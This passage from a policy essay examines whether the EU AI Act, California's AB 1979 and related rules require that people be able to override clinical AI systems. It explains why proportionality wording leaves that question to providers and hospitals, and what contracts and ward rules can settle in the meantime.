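Proportionality clauses leave someone else to decide whether human oversight must include the ability to override. Examples are "as appropriate and proportionate" in the AI Act, "reasonable steps" in AB 1979, and "few exceptions" in the AMA's policy.

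Legislators have good reason to use such wording. A rule that a person must approve every output might suit software that recommends surgery but would make an insulin pump useless. A rule that always allowed review after the fact would be too weak for software that manages blood thinners. Legislators can't list every system, and a list would soon be out of date.

The drawback is that the provider makes the first decision about what is proportionate. The Act requires it to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system, and a company has a commercial reason to prefer measures that are cheap and don't slow the software down. Authorities can disagree later, but by then hospitals may have built their routines around the product. Griesel and Matschak doubt that such flexibility suits high-risk systems.

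Vague wording also makes compromise easier, because people who disagree about override can vote for the same text if each expects their reading of it to prevail. The European Parliament sought stronger duties for deployers but also an exception to the stop button requirement, and got neither in full. AB 1979 likewise protects an ability to judge without defining that ability.

### Whether finished texts would settle it

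There is no authoritative answer as of December 2026, and the simplest explanation is delay. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, the Commission has not finished its guidance on the requirements, and the standard on human oversight is still a draft.

Article 22 of the GDPR shows that a finished law can settle a related question. European regulators have explained that a person without authority to change a decision does not count as meaningfully involved in it. Once completed, prEN 18229-3 could similarly settle what a provider must build to benefit from the presumption of conformity.

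BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft standard, describes the draft as mainly for organisations that supply AI systems and not specific to any sector. The standard is therefore unlikely to settle whether a nurse may decline a sepsis protocol without calling a doctor. It also would not bind an American hospital, or a European provider that chose to comply in some other way.

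### Conflicting evidence

The evidence about overriding also conflicts, but that only partly explains why laws and standards have not settled the question. The Commission proposed Article 14 in April 2021, before most of the experiments with doctors and language models were done. In California, objections from hospitals and doctors are a better explanation than uncertain research for why legislators weakened AB 1979.

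The evidence makes a uniform rule harder to defend. Overriding helped at a Seoul hospital where nearly all medication alerts were wrong, but case-by-case review can add errors when a system is very accurate. Given both findings, a legislator might well write a proportionality clause.

Better trials could show which systems need a person to check each case and which do better with a few targeted checks, but they could not show whether a patient is owed someone with the power to prevent a mistake in her own case, even if, across all patients, that person would cause more errors than they prevented. Lawmakers and standards bodies would have to decide that, and so far they have mostly avoided it.

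In the meantime, hospitals have to answer the question for themselves. A European hospital that buys a sepsis tool before August 2028 can use the contract to require a way to cancel automatic orders, and its ward rules to set out who may cancel them. A nurse may be unable to cancel an order, even with permission, if the contract doesn't require a cancel button, and she may be afraid to use the button if the ward rules don't say she can.
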